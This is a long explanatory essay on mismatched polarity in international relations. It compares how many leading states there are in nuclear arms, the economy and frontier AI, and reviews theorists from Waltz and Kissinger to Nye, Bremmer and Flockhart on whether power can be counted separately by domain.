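# Mismatched polarity across nuclear, economic and AI power

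## What does polarity mean, and how can it differ between domains?

In international relations, polarity is the number of leading powers, or poles, in the international system. A pole is a state whose capabilities place it in the top rank, so that all other states must take it into account. A system with one pole is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, one with three is tripolar, and one with more than three is multipolar, although many writers use "multipolar" for anything above two. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth report in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity* that scholars broadly agree that four or more states were poles before 1945, only the United States and the Soviet Union were by about 1950, and only the United States was by the 1990s.

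There is no such agreement about the present. The Munich Security Conference, an annual forum on security policy, found in its 2025 report that scholars variously call the world unipolar, bipolar, multipolar and even "nonpolar", meaning that power has spread too widely for a small group of states to settle matters among themselves. Scholars disagree partly over where to draw the line between great powers and other states, and partly over what to count as power. A domain is a kind of power measured separately, such as nuclear arms, economic weight or AI, and a state can be in the top rank in one domain and far below it in another. Mismatched polarity means that the number or identity of the poles differs between domains.

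### Who counts as a pole

Under the conventional definition, as Ikenberry and colleagues set it out, a pole is a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states can use to achieve their ends. It also excels in every component of state capability: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military might and institutional competence. The definition covers a state's capabilities, not its influence over others. A pole may fail to get other states to do what it wants, and in a unipolar system the other states can obey the pole, resist it or ignore it. The terms hegemony and empire describe those relationships.

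Because the definition is based on shares, applying it requires a threshold. Sometimes the choice of threshold hardly matters. In 2009, the United States accounted for 43 per cent of world defence spending and China for 7 per cent, according to Ikenberry and colleagues. The Cold War was less clear-cut, and analysts debated whether the Soviet Union had the full range of capabilities needed to qualify as a pole. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for a low threshold because great powers have never been quantitative equals. Under its standard, a state qualifies if it can influence the calculations of other leading states in peacetime and make a good showing against them in war. Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan were poles by that standard, though they would probably fail one that required near-parity.

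Scholars also differ over which resources count toward polarity. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition*, a journal article, identifies three camps. Writers such as Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) shaped the debate, count population, territory, wealth, arms and technology. Hal Brands and Benjamin Zala add intangibles such as ideological appeal and how other states perceive a pole's role. Nuno Monteiro and, less strictly, Barry Posen count military power and treat wealth and technology as the means of sustaining it. The article sides with Monteiro and Posen and concludes that the system is still unipolar, because only the United States can project force across the globe. It objects to the broad measure because nobody has explained how to weigh the components against one another, a problem that becomes acute when a state ranks high on one and low on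 another.

A historical example in the article shows how large such gaps can be. In 1937 the United States had 35 per cent of world manufacturing, against about 14 per cent for the Soviet Union, 11 for Germany and 3.5 for Japan. The world might well have counted as unipolar by manufacturing share. Yet scholars regard the period as multipolar, and the article cites this as evidence that polarity measures military power. It is equally good evidence that two accurate counts of poles in the same world can differ.

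Read strictly, the conventional definition rules out a phrase like "AI pole", because it requires a pole to excel in every component of power at once (Waltz insisted on ranking states by all their capabilities together). Speaking of poles in a single domain keeps the definition's requirement of an outsized share but drops the requirement of all-round excellence.

### Polarity and polarization

Rapkin, Thompson and Christopherson (1979), in *Bipolarity and Bipolarization in the Cold War Era*, distinguish polarity, the distribution of power among states, from polarization, the tendency of actors to cluster around the most powerful ones. An alliance can collapse in a week, which reduces polarization but leaves polarity unchanged, because each state keeps its factories and warheads.

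In *Bipolarity and War*, the political scientist Frank Wayman calls a system "power bipolar" when two hostile states are far more powerful than the rest, and "cluster bipolar" when most states belong to one of two tight, hostile camps. Europe went through all four combinations of these conditions in about fifty years. Between the First World War and the rise of Hitler, it had several powers and loose alignments. In the Second World War it still had several powers, but they fought in two camps. By the early 1950s there were two superpowers, each with its own bloc. The superpowers remained in the early 1970s, but their blocs had loosened.

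Wayman then compared both conditions with the record of war among major powers from 1815 to 1965. In the twentieth century, wars tended to be smaller when two states held most of the power, and war was more common when states had lined up in two camps. Only the result about power held for the nineteenth century. These correlations come from a small number of great powers, so they are weak evidence for a general law of politics. But "bipolar" can refer to either condition, and the two had opposite associations with war in the twentieth-century data, so it helps to specify which one is meant.

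Some theorists define polarity partly by alliances. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019) compares two systems with identical distributions of power and calls one unipolar and the other bipolar because their states are aligned differently. That usage is coherent, but it prevents us from asking whether a state's capabilities and alignments have diverged.

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) maps three decades of international collaboration and knowledge flows and concludes that the field is polarizing into two spheres of influence. This finding is about who works with whom and does not by itself establish that AI has two poles. The leaders of the two spheres could be very unequal in strength, or one sphere could contain a third country as capable as either leader.

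### The claim: two, three and several

Those who claim that polarity is mismatched today count two leading states in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), the United States and China. They count three in nuclear arms, adding Russia, and several in the economy, where the candidates besides the United States and China include Japan, Germany and India. If they are right, the number of great powers depends on the kind of power being counted. Analysts dispute all three counts.

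For AI, the British politician Tom Tugendhat and the technology entrepreneur Christopher Ahlberg argue in *The Two Empires of AI* that there are two poles, the United States and China. To count as a pole, a country must be able to design, train, run and secure advanced systems without anyone else's permission. They think this takes a small pool of elite talent, large amounts of energy and a great deal of capital. The Gulf states have the money and energy but lack the talent, while Britain has the talent but too little money and energy. *The Closing Window* (2026) also treats the United States and China as the primary actors in AI development, but allows that development could spread to more countries.

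A stricter observer might count only one AI pole. Financial Express' *The battle for AI hegemony* credits the United States with decisive advantages in frontier models, high-end compute and private capital, and China with the lead in research, patent volume and industrial deployment. The Jakarta Post's *Super Intelligence, anarchy, and the next Cold War* (2026) questions whether AI capability belongs to states at all, since companies build AI, whereas states built the hydrogen bomb. The more control governments have over their companies, the weaker this doubt becomes. Tugendhat and Ahlberg give the example of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, whose talent would come under American export controls in a crisis.

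The number of nuclear poles depends largely on China. *Averting AI Armageddon*, a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a bipolar nuclear order under the United States and Russia that became tripolar as China built up its forces. The Munich Security Conference's 2025 report was more cautious. It still ranked Russia as the only nuclear power on a par with the United States, with China apparently on its way to becoming the next. On AI, a separate CNAS study, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), deals with the contest between the United States and China. The Munich report sees the shift towards many powers as most advanced in the economy, yet it also describes a currency system in which the dollar has no rival, so the number of poles can differ even within a single domain.

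### Two kinds of mismatch

Two domains can differ in the number of poles, or they can have the same number of poles but different states as those poles. The table shows each type of mismatch beside a matched system, using three invented states.

| System | Nuclear poles | AI poles | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Arvia, Belmar | Arvia, Belmar | Two and two, the same states |
| Mismatch of number | Arvia, Belmar, Corland | Arvia, Belmar | Three and two; Corland leads only in nuclear arms |
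| Mismatch of identity | Arvia, Corland | Arvia, Belmar | Two and two; Corland leads only in nuclear arms, Belmar only in AI |

Counting the poles in each domain reveals a mismatch of number but not a mismatch of identity, since the last row is bipolar in both domains. In the mismatch of number, Corland has no advantage over its rivals, which match it in nuclear arms and surpass it in AI. In the mismatch of identity, Corland and Belmar each have an advantage over the other, and there is no common scale for comparing Corland's warheads with Belmar's AI systems.

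Nuclear power is said to have three poles (the United States, China and Russia) and AI two (the United States and China). These domains differ in the number of poles, but both AI poles are also nuclear poles. When economic power is included, the domains also differ in which states are powerful. Japan and Germany have large economies but no nuclear weapons of their own, while Russia has a vast arsenal and an economy that Foreign Policy's *Stop Saying the World Is Multipolar* (2023) put below Italy's.

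### Nuclear and AI terms

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, so it works only if the opponent believes that some weapons would survive its own attack. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States seek it by putting missiles on submarines, moving them around on vehicles or burying them in hardened silos. Wayman used the second-strike capabilities of the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s to illustrate power bipolarity, since each was strong enough to provide for its own defence.

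A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Suppose Corland has 200 warheads and an enemy could destroy 95 per cent of them in a surprise attack. Ten would remain, and missile defences might stop some of those. The two governments may judge differently whether the remainder is enough to deter the enemy, and Corland's rank by stockpile size does little to settle the question.

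A state that fears such an attack may adopt launch on warning, which means retaliating when its sensors indicate an attack, before enemy warheads have landed. This keeps its missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but its leaders may have only minutes to decide, on evidence that could be a false alarm.

Polarity terms apply differently to AI than to nuclear weapons, because the best AI systems keep improving. A state can drop out of the top rank in AI if it stops advancing, since a system that was among the best two years ago no longer is, whereas a well-maintained warhead from twenty years ago is as destructive as ever. Compute is the computing hardware and capacity used to train AI systems (produce them from data) and to run them. It is a convenient proxy for strength in AI because chips and power stations are easier to count than the quality of an unreleased system is to judge. But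 the proxy is imperfect, because states can also find ways to get more out of less hardware. Financial Express notes that American limits on chip sales pushed China to do this through smarter algorithms and alternative designs.

### Why the count matters

Russia is the clearest example of a state that is indispensable in one domain and marginal in another. Foreign Policy did not count it as a third pole despite its huge nuclear stockpile, citing its small economy and a military budget at most a quarter of China's. Yet when the Munich Security Conference surveyed people in the G7 countries, Brazil, India, China and South Africa, on average more than 80 per cent of respondents called the United States, China and Russia great powers. A treaty to limit the largest nuclear arsenals would achieve little without Russia, but an agreement between the builders of frontier AI might not need to include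 it.

The survey found wide gaps between how people see their own country and how others see it. In India, 78 per cent regarded their country as a great power, but outside Asia only minorities agreed. Germany showed the reverse, with 22 per cent of Germans regarding it as a great power while majorities did so in every other country surveyed except Japan and Britain. The survey covered the public, and the Munich Security Conference had no comparable data on political leaders. Official documents are not a neutral guide either. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Are We Still Counting Tanks* observes that governments with different agendas advocate multipolarity in these documents, so they use the word to advance their own position as much as to describe the world.

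Rivals can therefore agree on every figure for chips and warheads and still disagree about which of them is stronger. A government that ranks itself by its nuclear arsenal may expect deference from a rival that looks at AI and sees no reason to defer. How much AI would affect nuclear power is also unsettled. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks, would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. *Superpowers and AGI* holds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail.

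## Who has argued that power is distributed differently on different levels?

Foreign policy writers were counting the leading states separately for each kind of power decades before anyone treated AI as one of those kinds. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had far more military power than any other state, yet smaller states and even their own allies often refused to follow them. Several scholars concluded that a single count of poles could not describe such a world.

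They and their successors use "level" to mean a domain, such as arms or trade, or a rank, such as superpower or regional power. Some authors only describe how power is spread over the levels, while others try to explain who gets their way when a state is strong on one level and weak on another.

### Superpowers and disobedient allies

In *Gulliver's Troubles* (1968), a critique of American foreign policy, the Harvard political scientist Stanley Hoffmann set out an early scheme with three layers. The first, the capacity for nuclear destruction, had two poles. The second, everyday diplomacy, had many centres of decision, because middling and small states could defy the superpowers. The third, in which several more states would have serious nuclear forces, was only starting to form. Hoffmann connected the layers through the fear of nuclear war, which made the superpowers reluctant to use force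 and so gave other states room to manoeuvre. Brown (1968), in *Book Review of Stanley Hoffman's Gulliver's Troubles*, called this system "multi-hierarchical" and took the book's practical lesson to be that Washington and Moscow should learn moderation and work more through international organisations.

Kissinger made a similar division the same year in *Central Issues of American Foreign Policy*, shortly before he became President Nixon's national security adviser. He counted two military powers and expected their lead over the rest to grow in the following decade. In politics he saw many states acting independently, and he argued that military bipolarity had encouraged this. He reasoned that an ally does not need to obey its protector if it knows the protector will defend it anyway, for the protector's own reasons. The newly independent states had a similar freedom because the rivalry between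 the superpowers sheltered them from both.

This mechanism fits the American alliances in South-East Asia and the Middle East better than it fits NATO. In those two regions, the United States often seemed keener to defend the members than they were to defend themselves. The members concluded that they would lose nothing by refusing to cooperate, and Pakistan, for example, took American weapons with India in mind. In NATO's case, Kissinger observed that Europeans had feared a Soviet invasion in 1949 and feared it much less by the late 1960s. An ally that feels safer will probably obey less, whatever it believes about its protector, so Europe's growing independence may have had little to do with the number of superpowers.

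Kissinger also tried to explain why so much military strength brought so little influence. A threat to use nuclear weapons is hard to make plausible, even against a country that cannot retaliate. He thought a radio transmitter could put more pressure on many weak governments than a squadron of B-52 bombers could. Political scientists would call this a problem of fungibility, the ease with which power in one domain can be turned into power or influence in another. If military power were perfectly fungible, the two superpowers would have got their way on every level, and nobody would have needed to count the powers separately on each one.

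Kissinger (1973) added the economic level in *Address by Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger*. He told a conference in Washington that there were two superpowers militarily but at least five major groupings economically, and many more centres of influence politically. A powerful state had once needed to be strong in every category, he said, but an economic giant could now be militarily weak. Waltz quoted these lines in *Theory of International Politics* to attack them, because he thought that nobody could rank states one capability at a time.

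"Groupings" was a careful word, because Western Europe was not a state. Pauker (1973), in *A Personal View of the Multipolar World*, listed it as one of five major powers, alongside the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and China. Whether it counts as one pole, several or none depends on how far its governments act together, and the same question applies to the European Union in every later economic count. In a later transcript at the Ford Library Museum, Kissinger described "the five major centers" as the countries with the greatest capacity to determine peace or war. If he had the same five in mind, he was applying his economic count to the domain where he had previously found only two.

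### Overall strength and strength in one issue

Within two weeks of Kissinger's speech, Arab oil producers had cut their output and embargoed the United States. This fit his argument, because militarily weak states had coerced a superpower. But listing the levels of power gave no way to predict whether those states would keep winning.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye contrasted two explanations of which states set the rules. In the overall-structure explanation, states have a single ranking, in which military power matters most, and those at the top get the rules they want on every subject. A weaker state may gain an advantage in oil or fishing for a while, but stronger states will then use their advantages in other areas to offer or withhold things it needs until the results match the ranking again. In the issue-structure explanation, power in one subject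 is hard to use in another. Each subject has its own ranking, and the states that lead in it make its rules even if they are weak in other respects.

The invented states Arvia, Belmar and Corland illustrate how much these predictions differ. All three are nuclear poles, but only Arvia and Belmar lead in AI. Suppose they negotiate over who may buy advanced AI systems. If issue structure decides the outcome, Arvia and Belmar write the rules and Corland has to accept them. If overall structure decides it, Corland can demand better terms by threatening to leave arms control talks, and the AI agreement will reflect its nuclear rank. Which prediction holds depends on whether Corland can use a threat on one issue to gain influence on the other, a practice called issue linkage.

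Keohane and Nye tested these explanations and two others against several decades of international rules for the oceans and money, and against American relations with Canada and Australia. No single explanation fitted every case. The explanation based on overall power structure worked poorly for relations between the United States and Canada, where the use of force was unthinkable and officials dealt with each other through many channels. Canada did better in its disputes with Washington than its size would suggest. Rival nuclear powers are in nearly the opposite situation because each has to plan for the other's use of force, so Canada's success is a poor guide to what a weaker rival could achieve.

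### One superpower, several counts

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the usual debate was whether the world had become unipolar or multipolar. In *The Lonely Superpower* (1999), Samuel Huntington called it "uni-multipolar". He thought the lone superpower in a truly unipolar system could settle important questions by itself, whereas the United States needed help from some other major powers but could block whatever they tried to do without it.

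Huntington's levels are ranks of countries. He placed the United States at the top because he considered it pre-eminent in every domain, including the economy, the military, technology and culture. Next came major regional powers such as Russia, China, India and Brazil, followed by secondary regional powers such as Ukraine, Pakistan and Argentina. He expected the major powers to resent the superpower's interference in their regions, and the secondary powers to welcome it as protection against the major power next door. He expected real multipolarity to replace this arrangement after a decade or two. Because the same country led in every domain in his account, his "uni-multipolar" system is not a case of mismatched polarity, though the term is easy to misread as a claim that military power was unipolar and trade was multipolar.

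In *The New Rome Meets the New Barbarians*, Nye (2002) argued that power is distributed differently on different levels, comparing world politics to a three-dimensional game of chess. The top board was military and largely unipolar. The middle board was economic and multipolar, with the United States, Europe and Japan producing two-thirds of world output and China likely to become the fourth big player. The bottom board held everything that crosses borders outside government control, from bank transfers to terrorism and hacking. Power there was so widely dispersed that Nye thought it made no sense to count poles.

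Nye also warned that a player who watches only the military board will lose, because the boards have "vertical connections". In *This is No Time for Unilateralism*, Nye (2002) gave the example of American tariffs on European steel, which the British press reported had weakened Tony Blair at home when the Bush administration wanted his support for a campaign against Saddam Hussein. The tariffs had made a military coalition harder to build. Britain still joined the invasion of Iraq the following year, so the connection was real but too weak to change the result. The landmines treaty of the 1990s supports his argument better, because a coalition of campaigning organisations helped bring it about over the objections of the American military, the strongest player on the military board.

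The metaphor has no rule for predicting when a connection will be strong. Nye gave a partial answer in Project Syndicate's *Has Economic Power Replaced Military Might?*, where he argued that context determines whether economic or military resources produce more power. He recalled that at the end of the Cold War, some commentators expected economic strength to replace military strength and Japan and Germany to dominate the world. Their mistake is a warning to anyone who expects the newest domain to replace the others, but Nye's answer is little help to a government that has to decide in advance.

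Nye's count of military poles depends on how he defined the military board. He called it unipolar because only the United States had both intercontinental nuclear weapons and large modern forces that it could deploy globally. Russia also had intercontinental nuclear weapons, so a separate nuclear board would have had at least two poles in 2002. The chess metaphor doesn't determine whether nuclear and conventional forces should share a board.

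### Regions, status and crossed rankings

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver distinguished global from regional polarity in *Regions and Powers* (2003). At the global level they counted one superpower, the United States, and four great powers: China, Russia, Japan and the European Union, or its three largest members acting through it. A superpower needs broad capabilities and must be active in nearly every region. A great power can be weaker in some respects, but other leading states must treat it as a possible future superpower in their planning. Regional powers are poles in their own region but are not counted at the global level. South Asia, for example, had two, India and Pakistan, neither of which ranked as a great power.

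In their account, each region's rivalries mostly follow the regional balance of power. Outside powers become involved when local rivals look for allies, as Pakistan did with the United States and China. Their presence is rarely heavy enough to stop local rivalries from operating, as it was in Europe during the Cold War. The theory therefore mainly explains regional security outcomes. It was not designed to explain whether an advantage in technology can offset a disadvantage in arms.

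Buzan and Wæver's test for a great power depends partly on how other states respond to it. Zala (2013), in *Rethinking Polarity for the Twenty-first Century*, went much further and redefined polarity as the number of states that hold a special status in international society. Under this definition, two governments can count different numbers of poles without either miscounting. This makes it easier to study what leaders believe, but harder to say that a leader has misjudged the distribution of power, because leaders' beliefs are now part of what is being measured.

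In articles from 2009 onwards, the political scientist Jack Donnelly developed the concept of heterarchy, a general term for systems in which several rankings do not line up. He objected to sorting political systems into anarchy and hierarchy and then saying little about the rankings that exist without a government, a habit he traced to Waltz. States under anarchy have many rankings, and one state can stand above another in one ranking and below it in a different one. For example, Russia has a larger nuclear arsenal than China, but China is far stronger in AI. Heterarchy is a classification that applies to any number of rankings. It does not specify how many poles each ranking has or predict which ranking will matter in a dispute.

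### Companies as poles

All the theories so far assume that states are the leading actors on any level that has poles. Bremmer, a political scientist and the founder of a risk consultancy, dropped that assumption in *Who runs the world?* (2023). He defined a superpower as a country with global power in every domain and argued that none are left. In his view, there is now a set of separate but connected orders.

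Bremmer's security order is unipolar because only the United States can send forces anywhere in the world, and he expected it to stay that way for at least a decade. His economic order is multipolar because Washington cannot use its military power to set the rules of trade, and the European Union can make others accept its standards as a condition of access to its market. He described the digital order as still emerging, with technology companies as its leading actors. Bremmer acknowledged that China and Russia have nuclear weapons but set those weapons aside on the grounds that using them would still be suicide. Like Nye, he counted one military pole based on conventional reach, and neither of them defined the separate nuclear level that a claim of three nuclear poles requires.

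Bremmer's best evidence for company power comes from the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Western technology companies fended off Russian cyberattacks and kept Ukraine's leaders in contact with soldiers at the front. He believes that without them Russia would have knocked the country offline within weeks and won. He may be right, but nobody can check. The larger problem is that the companies were helping a side their home governments also supported. The case shows that digital power can affect a war, but not whether that power belonged to the companies or to the United States and its allies.

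A clearer case would be a company that defied its own government on something the government cared about and got away with it. Bremmer's other example comes closer. Social media companies could decide whether Donald Trump, then running for president again, could address hundreds of millions of people. But Trump was not in office, and silencing a candidate is different from resisting a state that can tax, regulate or break up a company. To count companies as poles, one would have to change the definition of a pole, which requires a state, and show that other leading actors have to deal with the company separately from its home country.

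Bremmer left the outcome open and described three scenarios. If Washington and Beijing tighten control and the companies comply, the digital order splits into two camps, each led by a state. If the companies instead keep pursuing global growth and stay out of both camps, they remain the leading powers in the digital world while states lead elsewhere. If governments keep losing power, the digital order becomes the dominant one, a condition he calls "technopolar". He thought the result would depend on how AI changes existing power structures, whether governments can regulate the companies and, above all, what the companies' leaders choose to do. The American and Chinese poles that Tugendhat and Ahlberg count in AI correspond to the first scenario.

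### When the levels disagree

The theories give quite different answers to the same practical question.

| Theory | Levels and poles | What happens when the levels disagree | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | Nuclear: two; diplomatic: many centres; wider nuclear layer still forming | Fear of nuclear war restrains the superpowers and frees smaller states | Explains |
| Kissinger | Military: two; economic: at least five; political: many centres | Allies sure of protection stop obeying their protector | Explains the political level only |
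| Keohane and Nye: overall structure | One ranking, led by the militarily strong | The strong bring each issue back into line with the ranking | Explains |
| Keohane and Nye: issue structure | A separate ranking for each issue | The leaders in an issue decide it | Explains |
| Huntington | One superpower; several major regional powers; secondary regional powers | The superpower can block but cannot settle matters alone; secondary powers seek its help | Explains |
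| Nye | Military: one; economic: three or four; transnational: no poles | Moves on one board affect the others; a player who watches one board loses | Mostly describes |
| Buzan and Wæver | Global: one superpower and four great powers; each region has its own poles | Regional rivalries follow the regional balance unless outsiders intervene | Explains regional security |
| Donnelly | Any number of rankings | No prediction | Describes |
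| Bremmer | Security: one; economic: several; digital: companies lead | Depends on whether companies side with governments, stay independent or overtake them | Mostly describes |

The sharpest disagreement is between the two explanations that Keohane and Nye compared, which cannot both be right about the same dispute. Under one, a mismatch is temporary because strong states use their strength wherever they need it, while under the other it lasts as long as power stays hard to transfer. The descriptive theories are compatible with either outcome, so they are harder to disprove but less informative. A government that relies on Nye's boards or Bremmer's orders knows to look at several kinds of power, but it still has to guess whether a rival's lead in AI will help that rival in a territorial dispute.

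In Kissinger's account, the concentration of military power causes political power to disperse. The other theorists mostly miss the possibility that the distribution of power on one level can cause a different distribution on another. A mismatch of this kind would not fade as states adjusted, because their adjustment creates it. Whether anything similar connects nuclear arms and AI is an open question, and none of these theories was written to answer it.

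### Orders without poles

Trine Flockhart, a professor at the European University Institute, rejects counting poles altogether. In *The arrival of the multi-order world and its geopolitical implications*, she argues that analysts who think in terms of polarity focus on a few powerful states, treat them as essentially alike and leave out their values and identities. She instead describes a world of several international orders, each a cluster of states around a leading state, with common rules and a common vision of the good life. She identifies an American-led liberal order, a Chinese-led Belt and Road order and a Russian-led Eurasian order. India, Brazil and other "swing states" sit between these orders and deal with whichever suits them.

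Flockhart and Bremmer both describe multiple orders, but Flockhart's are groups of countries, while Bremmer's are domains. France, for example, belongs to Flockhart's liberal order but has a place in Bremmer's security, economic and digital orders at once. A state can be a strong member of the liberal order while being weak in AI, and Flockhart's scheme does not distinguish between these kinds of strength.

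Flockhart counts Russia as a pole only in nuclear weapons, and she thinks the invasion of Ukraine makes more sense as an attempt to build a Russian-led order than as the behaviour of a great power in a multipolar system. She also points to the United Nations vote of 2 March 2022, when four states joined Russia in opposing a resolution that condemned the invasion and 35, including China, abstained. She reads the abstentions as a sign that many governments no longer accept the existing rules. But some may have abstained because they wanted to keep buying Russian weapons or grain, and we can't tell from the vote which motive they had.

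Flockhart's strongest example is the United States. In 2025 it imposed sweeping tariffs, made territorial threats against Canada and Denmark and, in her reading, stopped leading the liberal order. American capabilities had hardly changed, so counting poles would have shown almost no change. She thinks the liberal order could split, with most of Europe, Canada, Japan and others carrying on without the United States. She expects governments to handle more problems, including the governance of AI, within their own orders and fewer through global institutions.

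Her break with polarity is less complete than she suggests. Each of her three orders has a leading state, and to identify those leaders she has to judge which states are powerful enough to attract followers. Her clusters also resemble the polarization that Rapkin and colleagues described, with shared values added as part of the explanation. The distinction still matters when applying these theories to AI, because two countries equally far behind the leaders can face very different dangers if only one can rely on a friendly leader's systems.

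## Can poles be counted separately in each domain?

Kenneth Waltz thought it was a mistake to count poles separately in each domain, as Kissinger did. In *Theory of International Politics*, he argued that a state's strengths form a single total. If he was right, calling a state a "nuclear pole" or an "AI pole" identifies its greatest strength but reveals little about its overall rank. His critics doubt that anyone can calculate such a total. Much of the dispute concerns fungibility, or how well one kind of power converts into another, and there is enough history to test this.

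### Waltz's case for a single ranking

Waltz's argument has four steps. First, no government stands above states, so each has to look after its own security, a condition he called self-help. *Structural Realism after the Cold War* argues that even nuclear weapons, the greatest change in weaponry in modern history, left self-help in place. Second, a state that must look after itself uses everything it has. A threatened government may raise taxes, buy weapons, offer an ally better terms of trade and cut off an enemy's supplies, all in the same month and for the same purpose.

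Waltz argues that because capabilities work together, they "cannot be sectored and separately weighed". A state's rank therefore depends on its score across his whole list: population and territory, natural resources, the economy, military strength, and the stability and competence of its political system. AI is not on the list, but Waltz would presumably have treated it as part of economic and military strength rather than as a domain with its own poles.

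He gave no weights for the items. He admitted that states have different mixtures of capabilities, that the importance of each item changes over time and that observers sometimes misjudge states, as most misjudged Prussia before it defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. He still thought people could identify the great powers by common sense, much as they can identify the major firms in an industry with few sellers. He wanted only a rough ranking, which does not have to predict who will win a particular war or negotiation.

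The weak point is the move from the second step to the third. A state can use all its capabilities at once without being able to substitute one for another, just as a household facing a flood can use both its savings and its neighbours' help but cannot hold back the water with savings alone. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, argues that a single international ranking requires either that one issue dominate all the others or that resources convert easily, and he considers both conditions unrealistic.

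Waltz could answer that war is the dominant issue, because a state that loses a major war may lose everything else. This answer was stronger before 1945. Kitchen (2026) points out in *Methods of National Power Analysis* that nuclear-armed states have not used significant military force against one another, even in serious disputes. War is therefore an awkward common measure of power for these states, since they try hard to avoid fighting each other.

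### Power over whom, and to do what

The fullest reply to the single ranking comes from the political scientist David Baldwin. For Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, A has power over B when A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. A statement about power is therefore incomplete until it specifies whom A can influence and on what matter. (Baldwin calls the first of these the "domain" of power, a different use of the word from the one here, and the second its "scope".)

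Baldwin used this definition to explain why strong states so often fail against weak ones. The usual explanation is that the strong state had enough resources but used them badly, through lack of skill or will. Guzzini objects that this can account for any result after the fact, since a victory is taken as proof of power and a defeat is blamed on lack of resolve. Baldwin's alternative is that the state's resources were suited to a different task, like a great bridge hand in a game of poker. Planes loaded with nuclear weapons could help deter a nuclear attack on the United States, but they were no use for a rescue at short notice when North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968. A resource can even be a liability, as when having nuclear weapons makes it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations.

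Money is different because it has a recognised value and people accept it in exchange for almost anything. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory. A government has no market where it can trade part of its nuclear deterrent for leadership of the developing world. Baldwin allowed that some political resources convert better than others, and ranked money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats near the top. But he thought none of them was nearly as fungible in politics as money is in a market.

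Different kinds of power have no common unit, so any total depends on the weights someone chooses. Kitchen gives the example of Nigeria, whose measured GDP rose by 89 per cent overnight in 2014 when the government updated its statistics. Several formulas for national power would have shown the country becoming almost twice as powerful. Kitchen accepts that totals can help scholars build theories about the causes of major wars, which was Waltz's purpose, but considers them misleading for a government choosing a policy.

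Baldwin's argument is also a problem for counting poles by domain. A warhead count, like Waltz's total, measures means and doesn't show whether Russia can change Brazil's trade policy. But Guzzini warns that Baldwin's approach, taken to its conclusion, divides power into so many small relationships that nobody can say who governs. Kitchen offers a workable compromise of adding things up only where they are similar enough to substitute for one another. Warheads meet that standard fairly well and compute meets it roughly. "Military power" meets it poorly, because nobody knows how many submarines are equivalent to one satellite.

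### Art's defence of force

The political scientist Robert Art took the other side in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996). He argued that military strength affects matters other than war, though he did not claim that force converts as readily as wealth. He described two ways military strength has this wider effect. One is spill-over, as when American protection during the Cold War made allies in Europe and Asia secure enough to open their economies to one another. The other is issue linkage, in which a state trades military help for concessions on other issues.

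The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which rejects polarity altogether, gives a good example of how military and economic power are linked. It traces part of the dollar's dominance to a 1974 agreement between Kissinger and Saudi Arabia, which tied oil revenues in dollars to the American military presence in the Gulf. Central banks still hold about 58 per cent of their reserves in dollars. Military power is only part of the reason, because American markets account for nearly 40 per cent of the world's bond and stock assets and would attract foreign reserves even without military backing.

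Art and Waltz also suggested that power becomes more fungible as a state acquires more of it. Baldwin, in *Power and International Relations*, replied that they had confused fungibility with quantity. A rich person can buy more than a poor person, but a dollar buys the same amount for both. Baldwin is right about the concept, but Art's point partly holds, because a state that is strong in every domain rarely needs to convert one kind of power into another. The United States does not have to turn warheads into chips, because it already has both. Conversion matters most to states that are strong in some domains and weak in others, and these are also the states whose position differs between a single ranking and separate counts.

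Guzzini reports Art's further argument that, even if nobody can measure capabilities precisely, it would be absurd to deny that leaders sometimes form a rough sense of one another's strength. Guzzini answers that such an estimate works only as a convention, and only while leaders share it. This is a bigger problem for a new resource than for an old one, because diplomats had centuries to agree on what a battle fleet was worth and have had only a few years to think about a lead in AI.

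### Wealth into AI

Money is the most fungible resource, so wealth should be easier to convert into AI power than any other resource. Some of that conversion is quick, since a rich state can order chips, hire engineers and build a data centre within a few years. The United Arab Emirates did this well enough that a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in 2023, one of the largest openly available language models at the time.

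In the same year the United States extended its licensing rules for advanced chips to much of the Middle East, including the Emirates. Money can buy only what someone is willing to sell, and export controls take the most important component of AI off the open market. A state that cannot buy chips has to make them, which is far slower. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which already knew how to make advanced chips, announced a factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A newcomer would first have to learn how to make them, and it would need lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces.

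Money can also go into the wrong technology. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation Computer project, a ten-year programme to take the lead in AI with machines designed for logical reasoning. It trained many researchers and built working prototypes. But cheaper general-purpose computers improved faster, and AI later advanced mainly through systems that learn from data. Japan did not become a leader in AI despite its wealth, engineers and strong chip industry.

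### AI into military strength

Kitchen recommends asking how well any measure of power captures the resource, and how that resource affects somebody else. Everyone agrees that research capacity supports national power, for example, but few can link it to a particular capability. A state's best AI model is similarly hard to link to a particular capability. It might help to write software, plan supply routes or sort through satellite images, but the armed forces need secure networks, suitable data and trained people before they gain anything from it.

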